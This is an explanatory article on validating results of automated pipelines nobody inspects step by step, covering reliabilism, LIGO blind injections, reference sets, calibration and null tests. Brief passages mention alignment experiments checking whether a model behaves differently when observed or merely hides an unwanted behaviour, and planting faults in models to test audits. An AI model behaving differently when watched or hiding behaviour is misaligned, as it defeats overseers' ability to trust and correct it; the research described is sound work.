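# Validating results from automated analysis pipelines that no human inspects step by step

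## What is an opaque pipeline, and what could justify trusting its results?

An opaque pipeline is a series of automated processing steps whose intermediate results nobody examines before using the output. Much of modern science depends on such pipelines. Climate projections, epidemic forecasts and particle-physics measurements all come from long sequences of programs written by many people over many years, and researchers mostly look at the final output. Validating such a result means finding reasons to believe it without having followed the steps that produced it.

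Genome sequencing is an ordinary example. A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA as hundreds of millions of short fragments. One program discards poor-quality fragments. Another finds where each remaining fragment fits best on a reference genome, and a third lists variants, the positions where the person's DNA seems to differ from the reference. Further programs filter the list and look up each variant in databases. A geneticist then reads a table of perhaps a few dozen variants. Nobody has checked where the program placed each fragment, and checking them all would take longer than a working lifetime.

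Small error rates add up over a long pipeline. Suppose a pipeline has 30 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all 30 steps are right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so roughly one run in four contains an error. To get the whole chain right 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 3,000 runs. If errors were not independent, the share of error-free runs could range from 70%, if no two steps ever failed in the same run, to 99%, if the steps always failed together. A later filter may remove an error before it reaches the output, but a later step may also hide an error, so that the final table looks normal.

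AI systems now carry out many such steps. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write responses to prompts. An AI agent is an LLM with tools that let it write and run code, read the results and choose its next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades or labels another system's outputs, for instance by marking each of 10,000 chatbot answers as honest or deceptive.

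Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model, collect thousands of its responses, have an LLM judge score them and compare the average scores. They may want to know whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation, or whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour or only hidden it. Some researchers now hand this work to an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. The conclusions then come from an opaque pipeline, meaning one that no human inspects step by step. Some of these conclusions concern hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

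### Kinds of check and kinds of error

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that its output measures what people take it to measure. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) cites the standard definitions for computer simulations, in which verification compares the program with the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the model with the real world for the model's intended use. In the genome example, verification means checking whether the matching program places fragments as its algorithm prescribes, and validation means checking whether the listed variants are really in the patient's DNA.

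A system can pass the first check and fail the second. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death or readmission and rated asthmatics as low-risk. The statistics were correct, since hospitals treated asthmatic patients differently and the records reflected that care. But physicians tended to read the score as a patient's risk under the same care as everyone else, which the network had not estimated.

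Verification and validation are not always separable in practice. A simulation replaces continuous equations with calculations on a grid, and one common way to verify it is to make the grid finer and see whether the output settles on a stable value. But modellers sometimes choose their equations partly because they cancel out errors that the grid introduces. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that it is then hard to say what it would mean to verify and validate the simulation separately. The same problem arises in any pipeline whose builders adjusted several steps together until the end result looked right. Evidence for the pipeline as a whole then does not carry over to a single step used elsewhere.

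Errors in a pipeline can be random or systematic. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes random errors as sporadic and hard to reproduce. For example, two processes that run side by side may finish in an unusual order, so that one reads a value before the other has written it. Systematic errors recur whenever the same conditions do. A wrong setting, a biased dataset or a number format that cuts off digits will distort every run in the same way.

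Reproduction means obtaining the same result from the same data and code. It can expose random errors but not systematic ones, which recur in every run. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or an independently built analysis. It can also expose systematic errors, provided the second analysis does not share them. Separately written programs can produce very different results from the same data, as Les Hatton found with seismic software.

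### The test oracle problem

To test a program, you need a way to tell whether its output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that have none, which she called non-testable. Lecture slides by the software-engineering group COINSE give the plainest case, a program written to solve an unsolved problem. If people had an oracle, they would not have needed the program. In other cases an oracle exists in principle but takes too much work to use, as it would if a geneticist had to place every DNA fragment by hand.

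Scientific software often falls into one of these groups, because researchers usually build a pipeline to learn something they do not know. They must therefore rely on partial oracles, which can be wrong in two ways. Cem Kaner names both in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*: a miss, when the tester believes a faulty program has passed, and a false alarm, when the tester believes a sound program has failed. Kaner therefore treats an oracle as a fallible aid to the tester's decision. An LLM judge that grades another model's answers is an oracle of this kind.

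### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in the process that bears on whether to believe its result. A person can remedy ordinary opacity by learning more about the process. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if the limits of that person's nature make such knowledge impossible, and he held that much of computational science is essentially opaque to human beings.

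Durán and Formanek separate two obstacles within this definition. The first is access, since a computer may produce and discard its intermediate steps too fast for anyone to see them. The second is what they call surveyability. Even with a complete record, a person may not have time to check every step. A tiny program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who knows how the processor works, because they could justify each step. Most scientific programs are far too long for anyone to do this.

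A pipeline can be opaque in the sense used here even if people could understand it. Thirty short scripts, for example, may go unread because reading takes time. Julian Newman argues that opacity is largely a symptom of poor software engineering, and that well-structured code lets people find and correct mistakes. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity on purpose, since a well-designed module hides its inner workings from the programmers who use it. Newman's point holds for the thirty scripts, where an afternoon of reading may be the easiest check. It helps much less with a large neural network, whose workings consist of millions or billions of numbers. In both cases, if nobody has read the steps, there must be other grounds for believing the output.

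### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek base trust in a result on the reliability of the process that produced it. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies this idea to software. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it, whether or not anyone followed the steps.

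Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons to think it is, and those reasons must themselves rest on something reliable. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation in which agents move around a grid according to who their neighbours are. If a faulty random-number generator sets the agents' starting positions, nobody should trust the results, however well the rest of the program works. Each check therefore depends on another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot tell where the chain ends. In practice, scientists tend to stop at something simple enough to inspect directly, such as a signal they planted in the data themselves.

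In the 2026 chapter, Durán understands reliability as a propensity, meaning how often the system would be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. This demands more than a good record, because past runs are evidence of reliability only to the extent that they resemble future runs.

Durán and Formanek name four ways to support a claim of reliability. They give the most weight to verification and validation, which rest on mathematics and on comparison with measurements. These methods are limited by a shortage of measurements, because people often run simulations where data are sparse. Researchers can sometimes get around this by comparing individual parts of the simulation with experiments on just those parts.

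Robustness analysis tests whether a result holds when researchers change the model substantially. Marco Ajelli and colleagues, whose work Durán and Formanek use as their main example, compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, in a population modelled on detailed Italian data. The other divided the country into cells around airports and treated the people within each cell as mixing more or less uniformly. The simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the share of the population infected was 5% to 10% larger in the model with uniform mixing, a gap the researchers traced to that assumption. The close match in timing is good evidence that the timing does not depend on how a modeller represents contacts. The comparison does not test the starting conditions, because the researchers deliberately made them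 identical in both simulations.

The third support is a history of successes and failures. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and learn from disasters. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to catch a software fault. Each of these flaws is now a warning sign in other systems.

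Expert knowledge comes last, and Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a model and know roughly what results to expect. Climate scientists have to rely more on expert judgement because data for validation are scarce. But a researcher who looks for bugs only when a result is surprising will miss wrong results that match expectations.

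High accuracy on a test is not enough to justify trusting a system's results. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether the network had merely memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. This was a sensible check, and it showed that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But it could not show that the difference had anything to do with criminality, which depends on laws, courts and social conditions. The network's only information about criminality was the labels. Durán concludes that technical performance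 is one kind of support among several. A system also needs a sound connection to established knowledge in the relevant science, and other researchers must be able to dispute its results.

### Objections to the view

A good track record may not carry over to new cases. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local clinicians' judgement. Reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims, so even the American record was weaker evidence than it seemed.

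As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, John Symons and Jack Horner see a deeper obstacle in software's many conditional branches, where what the program does next depends on whether a condition holds. With 27 independent conditions, a program has more than 100 million possible paths, and with 100 it has about 10<sup>30</sup>. One path can contain a fault even when every neighbouring path works correctly. Symons and Horner conclude that ordinary statistics may not describe how errors are distributed in software, and that the alternative of testing every path is infeasible.

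The objection is strong against claims about all possible inputs but weaker against claims about average performance. If researchers draw test cases at random from the same inputs the pipeline will process in use, and can tell which outputs are wrong, the share of wrong outputs is a sound estimate of the error rate, wherever the faults lie in the code. However, random sampling does not show that rarely used code paths are correct, or that the pipeline works on inputs from other sources.

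In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), Ramón Alvarado doubts that outside evidence can be enough, partly because a technical device's reliability depends on its internal features, including where its errors come from. A person who relies on the device needs to know how it fails as well as how often it works. Alvarado also questions whether sound methods justify trust in the tools that people build with them. Arithmetic is sound, but we trust a person's sums only if the person has shown some ability to add. A pipeline likewise needs its own evidence of reliability, even if every method in it is well established.

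Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, including how that person interprets the output. They worked with KIARA, a German project developing a robot to explore sites contaminated with radioactive material. When the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that it is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will stay cautious. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for sources that are solid objects. A police officer who does not know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one, even though the map worked as intended.

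Schmidt and Blatt also hold that a system must be more reliable when the stakes are higher. Philosophers dispute whether the seriousness of a possible mistake can change what a person knows, but it clearly changes how much checking is reasonable before acting. Since most users cannot check the system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, with access to a list of its main components, design choices and foreseeable problems. This brings their view closer to Alvarado's, because the certifiers would need to know a fair amount about how the system works inside.

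Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that if an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for what it does. This matters because scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because they trust the people who did it. Trust in this sense goes beyond reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays it and has to answer for doing so. When a biologist uses a microscope she could not explain, she is trusting engineers who could. Better test results would not answer the objection, because they would not give anyone that understanding of the AI system.

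Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use opaque AI, but says their account leaves out responsibility. One possible reply is that human minds are opaque too, and science copes by using methods that catch typical human mistakes. Koskinen answers that whatever went on in a scientist's head, she must still offer a public justification that others can examine, while an opaque system's output may come without one.

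Koskinen accepts an exception that covers a good deal of current AI use. If the system only suggests a hypothesis and people then test it by other means, its opacity does no harm. For example, the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, and doctors could then study the drug itself. A pipeline that produces a measurement is different, since there is often no other way to obtain the number.

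### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys later turned against reliabilism. A system that is almost always right can still make an occasional error so bad that people should stop relying on it, even though a single error hardly changes its success rate. For example, a face-matching program that has always picked the right suspect might place an innocent person at a crime scene. In the 2025 paper, Durán defends reliabilism against this challenge by asking what went wrong in each kind of case.

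The computer scientist Judea Pearl suggests looking for the fault in the calculation, the method, or a change in the surroundings. The Ariane 5 failure combined a faulty calculation with a change in surroundings. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996 because its guidance software failed to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited a rocket with a different flight path.

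Durán's remedies depend on the cause of the error. If a serious error might be random, researchers should rerun the system under the same conditions and treat the error as systematic if the same one recurs. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should stop relying on the system until the old conditions return or someone extends it to the new ones. If the evidence of reliability was of the wrong kind, as with the "criminal" faces, researchers must give up that evidence once better evidence is available.

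Sometimes a system lacks a necessary check. NarxCare, which scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. For such cases, Durán relies on scrutiny by doctors and other scientists, who can override the system. Durán grants that checking every output this way would defeat the purpose of automation, and reserves such scrutiny for critical cases.

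These remedies are sensible, but most of them begin after somebody has noticed the error. A wrong average in a table is much easier to overlook than a rocket breaking up, and a researcher who does not know the average is wrong will see a second run with the same result as confirmation. Durán's defence therefore works only for pipelines whose errors somebody can detect.

### What a reliabilist has to measure

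Anyone who defends an opaque pipeline's result on these grounds needs an estimate of how often the pipeline is wrong on inputs like the one in question. The estimate should give separate figures for misses and false alarms, since a pipeline that never reports an effect raises no false alarms but misses every real effect. It should also state which inputs the figures apply to. For the genome pipeline, that means finding out how many real variants it misses, how many false ones it reports, and whether those rates hold for patients whose ancestry differs from that of the people its developers tested it on.

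Rare errors with grave consequences need to be searched for deliberately, because they barely change an average. If a second program or an LLM judge checks the pipeline, its own error rates matter, and so does the chance that it goes wrong on the same cases. A judge that is right 95% of the time is of little use if the 5% it gets wrong are cases the pipeline also gets wrong. Finally, somebody has to find out what readers conclude from the output, because if most of them misread a correct number, they still end up with a false belief.

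## How can a pipeline be tested when the right answer is unknown?

When researchers cannot check a pipeline's answer on real data, they can use a known-answer test, which runs the pipeline on data whose correct answer they already know. Sometimes they plant the answer, for instance by adding an artificial signal to a recording, and sometimes they use a case that other people have already worked out carefully. The share of known answers that the pipeline fails to find estimates its miss rate, but measuring false alarms requires a separate test on data that contain no effect. Researchers can also test a pipeline without knowing any answers, by checking that its outputs are consistent with one another.

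### The blind injection of September 2010

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out when very dense objects, such as black holes, collide. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO collaboration, with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, and the Virgo collaboration, with one near Pisa in Italy, were trying to. Each detector compares the lengths of two arms, 3 or 4 kilometres long, because a passing wave stretches one and shrinks the other. Earthquakes, aircraft and faulty electronics also disturb the measurement, so long chains of software search the recordings for the expected pattern, a "chirp" that rises in frequency as two objects spiral together.

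The collaborations agreed in advance that a small team could secretly plant signals in the data, or plant none. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, the LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall that the team had about five people and that even many top managers did not know its plans. The team planted a signal by nudging the detectors' mirrors, so the instruments responded much as they would to a real wave. This tested everything from the hardware to the final vote. The nudges left a trace in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to open, and the details went into a sealed envelope.

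On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert flagged a possible gravitational-wave signal. Nine people discussed it for about half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes to look for a flash of light. They called the signal the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. Over the next six months, scientists looked for any other cause. They checked the seismometers, microphones and magnetometers at each site, and repeated the analysis after removing a loud burst of noise that had occurred nine seconds before the signal ended. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) estimated that noise alone would produce such a strong candidate about once in 7,000 years.

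They also wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and an independent committee reviewed the work. In March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. According to LIGO, they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce the first detection. On 14 March, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, Jay Marx, opened the envelope, and they learned that the signal was fake.

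The pipeline had found the planted signal, but two of the scientists' conclusions did not match what was in the envelope. They had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, while the secret team had meant to simulate a black hole merging with a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours the scientists traced both differences to the software that had planted the signal, which used an outdated model of the wave's shape and had a sign error in the signal sent to one detector. Once they allowed for these faults, the analysis gave the right values. A failed known-answer test can therefore mean that the test itself is wrong, and to check this, researchers need a record of exactly what they planted.

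An earlier blind injection had exposed a weakness in the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the pipeline found the planted merger and then discarded it, because a rule excluded times of strong ground motion and earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Louisiana site. A closer look showed no sign that the shaking had produced the candidate. The automatic rule alone would have lost it, though the scientists thought they would probably have pursued such a candidate anyway.

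Blind injections also tested people's judgement. Kanner and Weinstein write that some colleagues tended to explain any candidate away, while others badly wanted it to be real. The possibility of a fake gave both groups a reason to doubt themselves. The exercise made the collaborations agree, for the first time, on how much evidence they would need. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaborations reused the 2010 checklist.

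By then LIGO had become Advanced LIGO, with much more sensitive detectors. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, report that it made no blind injections in its first observing run and planned none for later runs. They give no reason, but the timing suggests that scientists no longer needed a rehearsal, since the first real signal came four days before the run's planned start and two more followed by the end of the year. Another secret fake would have taken months of work and given everyone a reason to doubt the real signals. Even in 2015, when no injection team was active, scientists searched dozens of data channels to make sure that nobody had planted the first signal. LIGO continued to plant signals openly, and *O4 Hardware Injections* describes how the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center (GWOSC), which publishes the data, marks their times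 in its files.

### An injection missing from the records

Planted signals can mislead later researchers if nobody records them. LIGO planted thousands of signals in its early years, and *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) stresses that LIGO carefully catalogued their times so that users could exclude them. For the 2009–2010 run, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* gives the times of six blind injections and blind-injection tests, the last being the Big Dog. The list for the previous run, from 2005 to 2007, was incomplete.

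Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, discovered this by accident. To measure how much search software had improved, they ran a modern pipeline on the old data after removing every injection they could find in public and internal records. Their strongest candidate, dated 5 June 2007, looked like a merger of two neutron stars of 1.82 and 1.24 solar masses. The pipeline estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong less than once in a billion years. Only the Louisiana detector was running at the time, and the 2007 software required a signal in at least two detectors, so nobody could have found it then.

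A spike of noise at almost exactly the moment of the merger looked suspicious, because it might have come from someone planting a signal and cutting it off too early. No list showed an injection within four hours. Fong and colleagues then examined the channels that recorded commands to move the mirrors. The channel for ordinary injections showed nothing comparable, but the one for blind injections contained the chirp. The public list now includes GW070605, and *Additional blind hardware injections in S5* (Iosif, 2026) reports that two blind injections have been added to it.

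The pipeline's false-alarm estimate was sound, because noise had not produced the signal. But a calculation about noise could not distinguish a neutron-star merger from a person moving a mirror. Fong and colleagues also point out that a plot of the data showed the spike but no visible chirp, so someone judging by eye could easily have dismissed the candidate as an instrument fault. The command channel proves that dismissing it would have been a mistake.

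Fong and colleagues also used the Big Dog to compare the old and new pipelines. The new pipeline detected it with a false-alarm rate far below the original rate of one in 7,000 years. They estimate that the new pipeline finds about 55 times as many signals as the old one at the original rate, based on the distances at which it can detect signals at that rate. This figure is rough because the old pipeline's performance is inferred from this one planted signal, which may have been unusually faint for its distance.

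### Reference sets

Researchers can sometimes establish the correct answer for a real case by putting far more work into it than anyone could routinely. Any laboratory can then use the result as a reference set to test its own pipeline.

A widely used example in genetics comes from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The consortium has used several sequencing technologies and many analysis programs to study the DNA of a few volunteers. For each person, it publishes a list of variants and a map of the regions where it considers the list reliable. A laboratory can buy DNA from the same people's cells, run it through its own sequencing machine and software, and compare its list with the published one. Published variants that the laboratory did not report are misses, and variants it reported inside the reliable regions that are not on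 the published list are false alarms.

This provides the two error rates needed for the genome pipeline in the previous section. Laboratories can also see where the errors are by counting them separately for different kinds of variant and different parts of the genome. However, all the rates come from the DNA of a handful of people, and developers have used that DNA many times to improve their programs.

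### When the reference answer is wrong

The people and programs that produce reference answers can make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their answers from specialists. The researchers adapted the problems to have numerical answers, partly because an LLM judge could have made errors when deciding whether two formulas were equivalent. They then gave the problems to AI agents that could write code and search the web.

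The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right. An automated review also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the final marking accepted more than one answer.

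Errors in a reference set matter more when the pipeline being tested is more accurate. Suppose a reference set gives the wrong answer in 5 cases out of 100, and a pipeline is wrong in one other case. The pipeline will score 94%, and five of the six disagreements will be errors in the reference set. Even a perfect pipeline could score only 95%, so the score would be little help in deciding which of two very good pipelines was better.

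Checking disagreements between the pipeline and the reference answers helps, but it misses errors they share. Chance agreement was unlikely in TheoPhysEval because the answers were hard to guess. But a specialist and an agent could both have copied the same faulty formula from a published paper, and some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. To find shared errors, someone would also have to recheck some of the answers that agreed.

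### Simulation-based calibration

Many pipelines report a range of plausible values instead of a single answer. Suppose epidemiologists want to estimate how many people each infected person infects on average. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before they see the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. For complicated models, software usually cannot calculate the posterior exactly, so it generates many random draws from it. If the software is faulty, the draws may still look reasonable.

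Sean Talts and colleagues describe a test for such software in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It works as follows:

1. Draw a value at random from the prior, say 1.8 new infections per person, and treat it as the truth.
2. Use the model to simulate data from an epidemic with that value.
3. Run the inference software on the simulated data without telling it the true value, and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
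4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value. This number, from 0 to 99, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat the process with a new true value each time, perhaps 1,000 times, and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the software works correctly, all 100 possible ranks are equally likely. The first two steps produce a true value *θ* and simulated data *y* with probability p(*θ*)p(*y*|*θ*), which equals p(*y*)p(*θ*|*y*). So among all the simulations that would give the same data *y*, the true values follow p(*θ*|*y*), which is the posterior. If the software is correct, the 99 draws also come from the posterior, so the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. This assumes that the draws are independent. Many algorithms produce each draw by slightly changing the last one, so users may need to keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth.

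With 1,000 repetitions sorted into 20 equal groups of ranks, each group should contain about 50. Chance alone will keep most groups between about 36 and 64. Larger departures often suggest what is wrong:

- **Too many very low and very high ranks:** the posterior is too narrow, so the software is overconfident.
- **Too many ranks in the middle:** the posterior is too wide.
- **Too many low ranks:** the software's estimates tend to be too high, because most of its draws are above the truth.
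- **Too many high ranks:** the estimates tend to be too low.

Software that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass the test, because the true value also comes from the prior. Researchers also need to check that the estimates get closer to the true value as they simulate more data. The test can verify the software but cannot validate the epidemiologists' model, because the simulated data come from that model.

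### Metamorphic testing

People often know how a program's output should change when its input changes, even if they don't know the right output for any input. For example, shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet must not change the mean of a column. If it does, the program is faulty, whatever the true mean is. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced this approach in 1998 as metamorphic testing. It partly addresses the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of testing a program when the right output is unknown.

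Can Firtina and Can Alkan tested genome pipelines by shuffling their input in *On genomic repeats and reproducibility* (2016). A sequencing machine's DNA fragments come in no meaningful order, so shuffling them should not change the list of variants. But when Firtina and Alkan ran the same tools with the same settings on the shuffled fragments, they got different lists. Some fragments come from stretches of DNA that appear in several places in the genome. The program that matches fragments to the genome picked one of those places at random, and shuffling changed its choice. Several common variant-finding programs did not handle this ambiguity properly. Firtina and Alkan could find the problem without knowing which variants the person really had.

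A gravitational-wave pipeline is another example. A wave from a source twice as far away arrives half as strong. If researchers halve the strength of a simulated signal and change nothing else, the pipeline's distance estimate should roughly double, apart from the effects of noise. If the estimate stays the same, something is wrong with the software.

Passing one such test is weak evidence, because many wrong programs pass too. A program that should calculate a mean but always returns zero will give the same result before and after the numbers are shuffled. Adding 5 to every number will expose it, because the result should rise by 5. But a program that calculates the median instead of the mean passes both tests. Changing only the largest number can reveal this mistake, because it should alter the mean but not usually the median. Each relation rules out some faults, and testers choose relations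 according to the mistakes they think are likely. An error that satisfies every relation, such as a distance that is always 10% too large, will go undetected.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose researchers plant 20 signals and the pipeline finds all 20. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the pipeline misses a fraction *m* of such signals, and each result is independent, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − *m*)<sup>20</sup>. With a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 36%, so a perfect score would be no surprise. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

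(1 − *m*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.139.

A perfect score on 20 signals therefore still allows a miss rate of about 14%. If the pipeline had missed one of the 20, the bound would rise to about 22%. For larger tests with no misses, 3 divided by the number of planted signals is a good approximation:

| Planted signals, all found | Highest miss rate still allowed (95% confidence) |
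|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The row for 50 matches a real test. *Search for gravitational waves from Scorpius X-1* (2019) looked for a continuous wave from a neutron star, using vetoes, rules that discard suspicious candidates. To check that the vetoes did not discard real signals, the physicists added 50 artificial signals to the data, and the vetoes removed none of them. That result is consistent with the vetoes discarding up to 5.8% of similar signals. The physicists had designed the whole search to miss 5% of signals at its stated sensitivity, so the test could not quite rule out that the vetoes doubled the losses.

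Showing that a pipeline has a small miss rate takes many planted signals. Planting signals in software is quick, so LIGO's scientists use large numbers of them to measure miss rates. They use the slower method of moving the detector's mirrors to check that the software signals are realistic.

### Planted cases may differ from real ones

The bound on the miss rate applies to real signals only if the planted ones resemble them. Researchers often plant cases that are easier to find. In the search for Scorpius X-1, the physicists placed their artificial signals away from known sources of interference. Most of the signals were near the limit of detection, but the physicists strengthened any that were too weak to detect. That was reasonable for a test of the vetoes, which can discard only what the search has already found, but the result of 50 out of 50 doesn't measure the share of all real signals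 that the search would find.

Reference sets also tend to be easy, because people can establish answers most reliably in easy cases. Early Genome in a Bottle lists left out many repetitive regions of the genome, where short DNA fragments are hard to place. In *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (2022), Justin Wagner and colleagues used newer sequencing methods to extend the reliable regions for one volunteer from 85% to 92% of the reference genome, not counting the sex chromosomes. They compared one set of results from short fragments with both lists and found eight times as many misses with the new list, because the old one had left out most of the places where the pipeline failed.

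A planted signal can also differ physically from a real one. Biwer and colleagues note that pushing a detector's mirror does not affect the detector exactly as a gravitational wave does. They understand the difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies. The lasers that now push the mirrors are also too weak to imitate the final, high-frequency part of some nearby neutron-star mergers. Researchers who plant faults in AI models to test audits also have to consider how closely those faults resemble naturally occurring ones.

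Finally, people can plant only the kinds of signal they have thought of. The Big Dog was well within the range of its search, which covered combined masses up to 25 Suns. The collaborations had lowered that limit from 35, partly because noise more often resembled the signals of heavier pairs, which they left to a separate search. The first real signal, in 2015, came from two black holes with a combined mass of about 65 Suns. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) includes an extract from the collaborations' analysis showing that the program that first detected this signal made very few assumptions about what a signal should look like.

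## How often does it report something when nothing is there?

A pipeline that finds every planted signal may also report signals that do not exist. Researchers check for this with a null test, in which they run the pipeline on data that contain no effect and count how often it reports one. For example, a team studying how training changed an AI model could collect two batches of answers from the same model and analyse them as if they came from two different models. Any difference the pipeline reported would be a false alarm.

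Most statistical software is designed to have a certain false-alarm rate. By convention, researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. The software calculates this probability from assumptions about the noise in the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the real false-alarm rate will differ from the intended, or nominal, 5%. Researchers can test whether the two rates match.

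A pipeline run 1,000 times on null data with a 5% threshold should produce about 50 false alarms, and chance will usually keep the number between 36 and 64. If it produces 120, the best estimate of its true false-alarm rate is 12%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point, and the usual 95% margin is twice that, or 2 points either way. Smaller tests give less precise estimates. In 100 runs, a pipeline with a true rate of 5% will produce eight or more false alarms about one time in eight, so eight alarms are only weak evidence that the true rate is above 5%.

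The difference between a 5% and a 12% false-alarm rate matters most when real effects are rare. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and their pipeline detects 80 of the true ones. At 5%, the 900 false hypotheses produce 45 false alarms, so 36% of the reported effects are false. At 12%, they produce 108, so 57% are false.

### Many tests at once

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of brain cells. The software divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often more than 100,000, and tests whether each one responds to a task. If none of 100,000 voxels responds and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 5,000 will still seem to respond.

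In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A few voxels inside the fish seemed to respond, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Such corrections usually aim to limit the familywise error rate, here the chance that an analysis reports at least one false response in the brain. The salmon study showed the risk of making no correction, but it did not establish whether the corrections other researchers used kept the rate at 5%.

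### Resting brains as null data

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, measured the false alarm rate of the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They used public scans of 499 healthy people from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu who had simply rested in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if these people had followed a timetable of activity and rest, such as 10 seconds of each. Since nobody had done a task, any task response the packages detected would be a false alarm.

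The researchers drew random groups of people and either tested one group for a response or compared two groups. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in all.

Most fMRI studies look for clusters of neighbouring voxels, because tests of single voxels miss many weak effects. The analysis has four steps:

1. Calculate a *p*-value for each voxel, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a response at least as strong.
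2. Keep the voxels whose *p*-value is below a chosen threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001.
3. Join neighbouring voxels that remain into clusters.
4. Work out what size of cluster chance would exceed in only 5% of analyses, and report any cluster larger than that.

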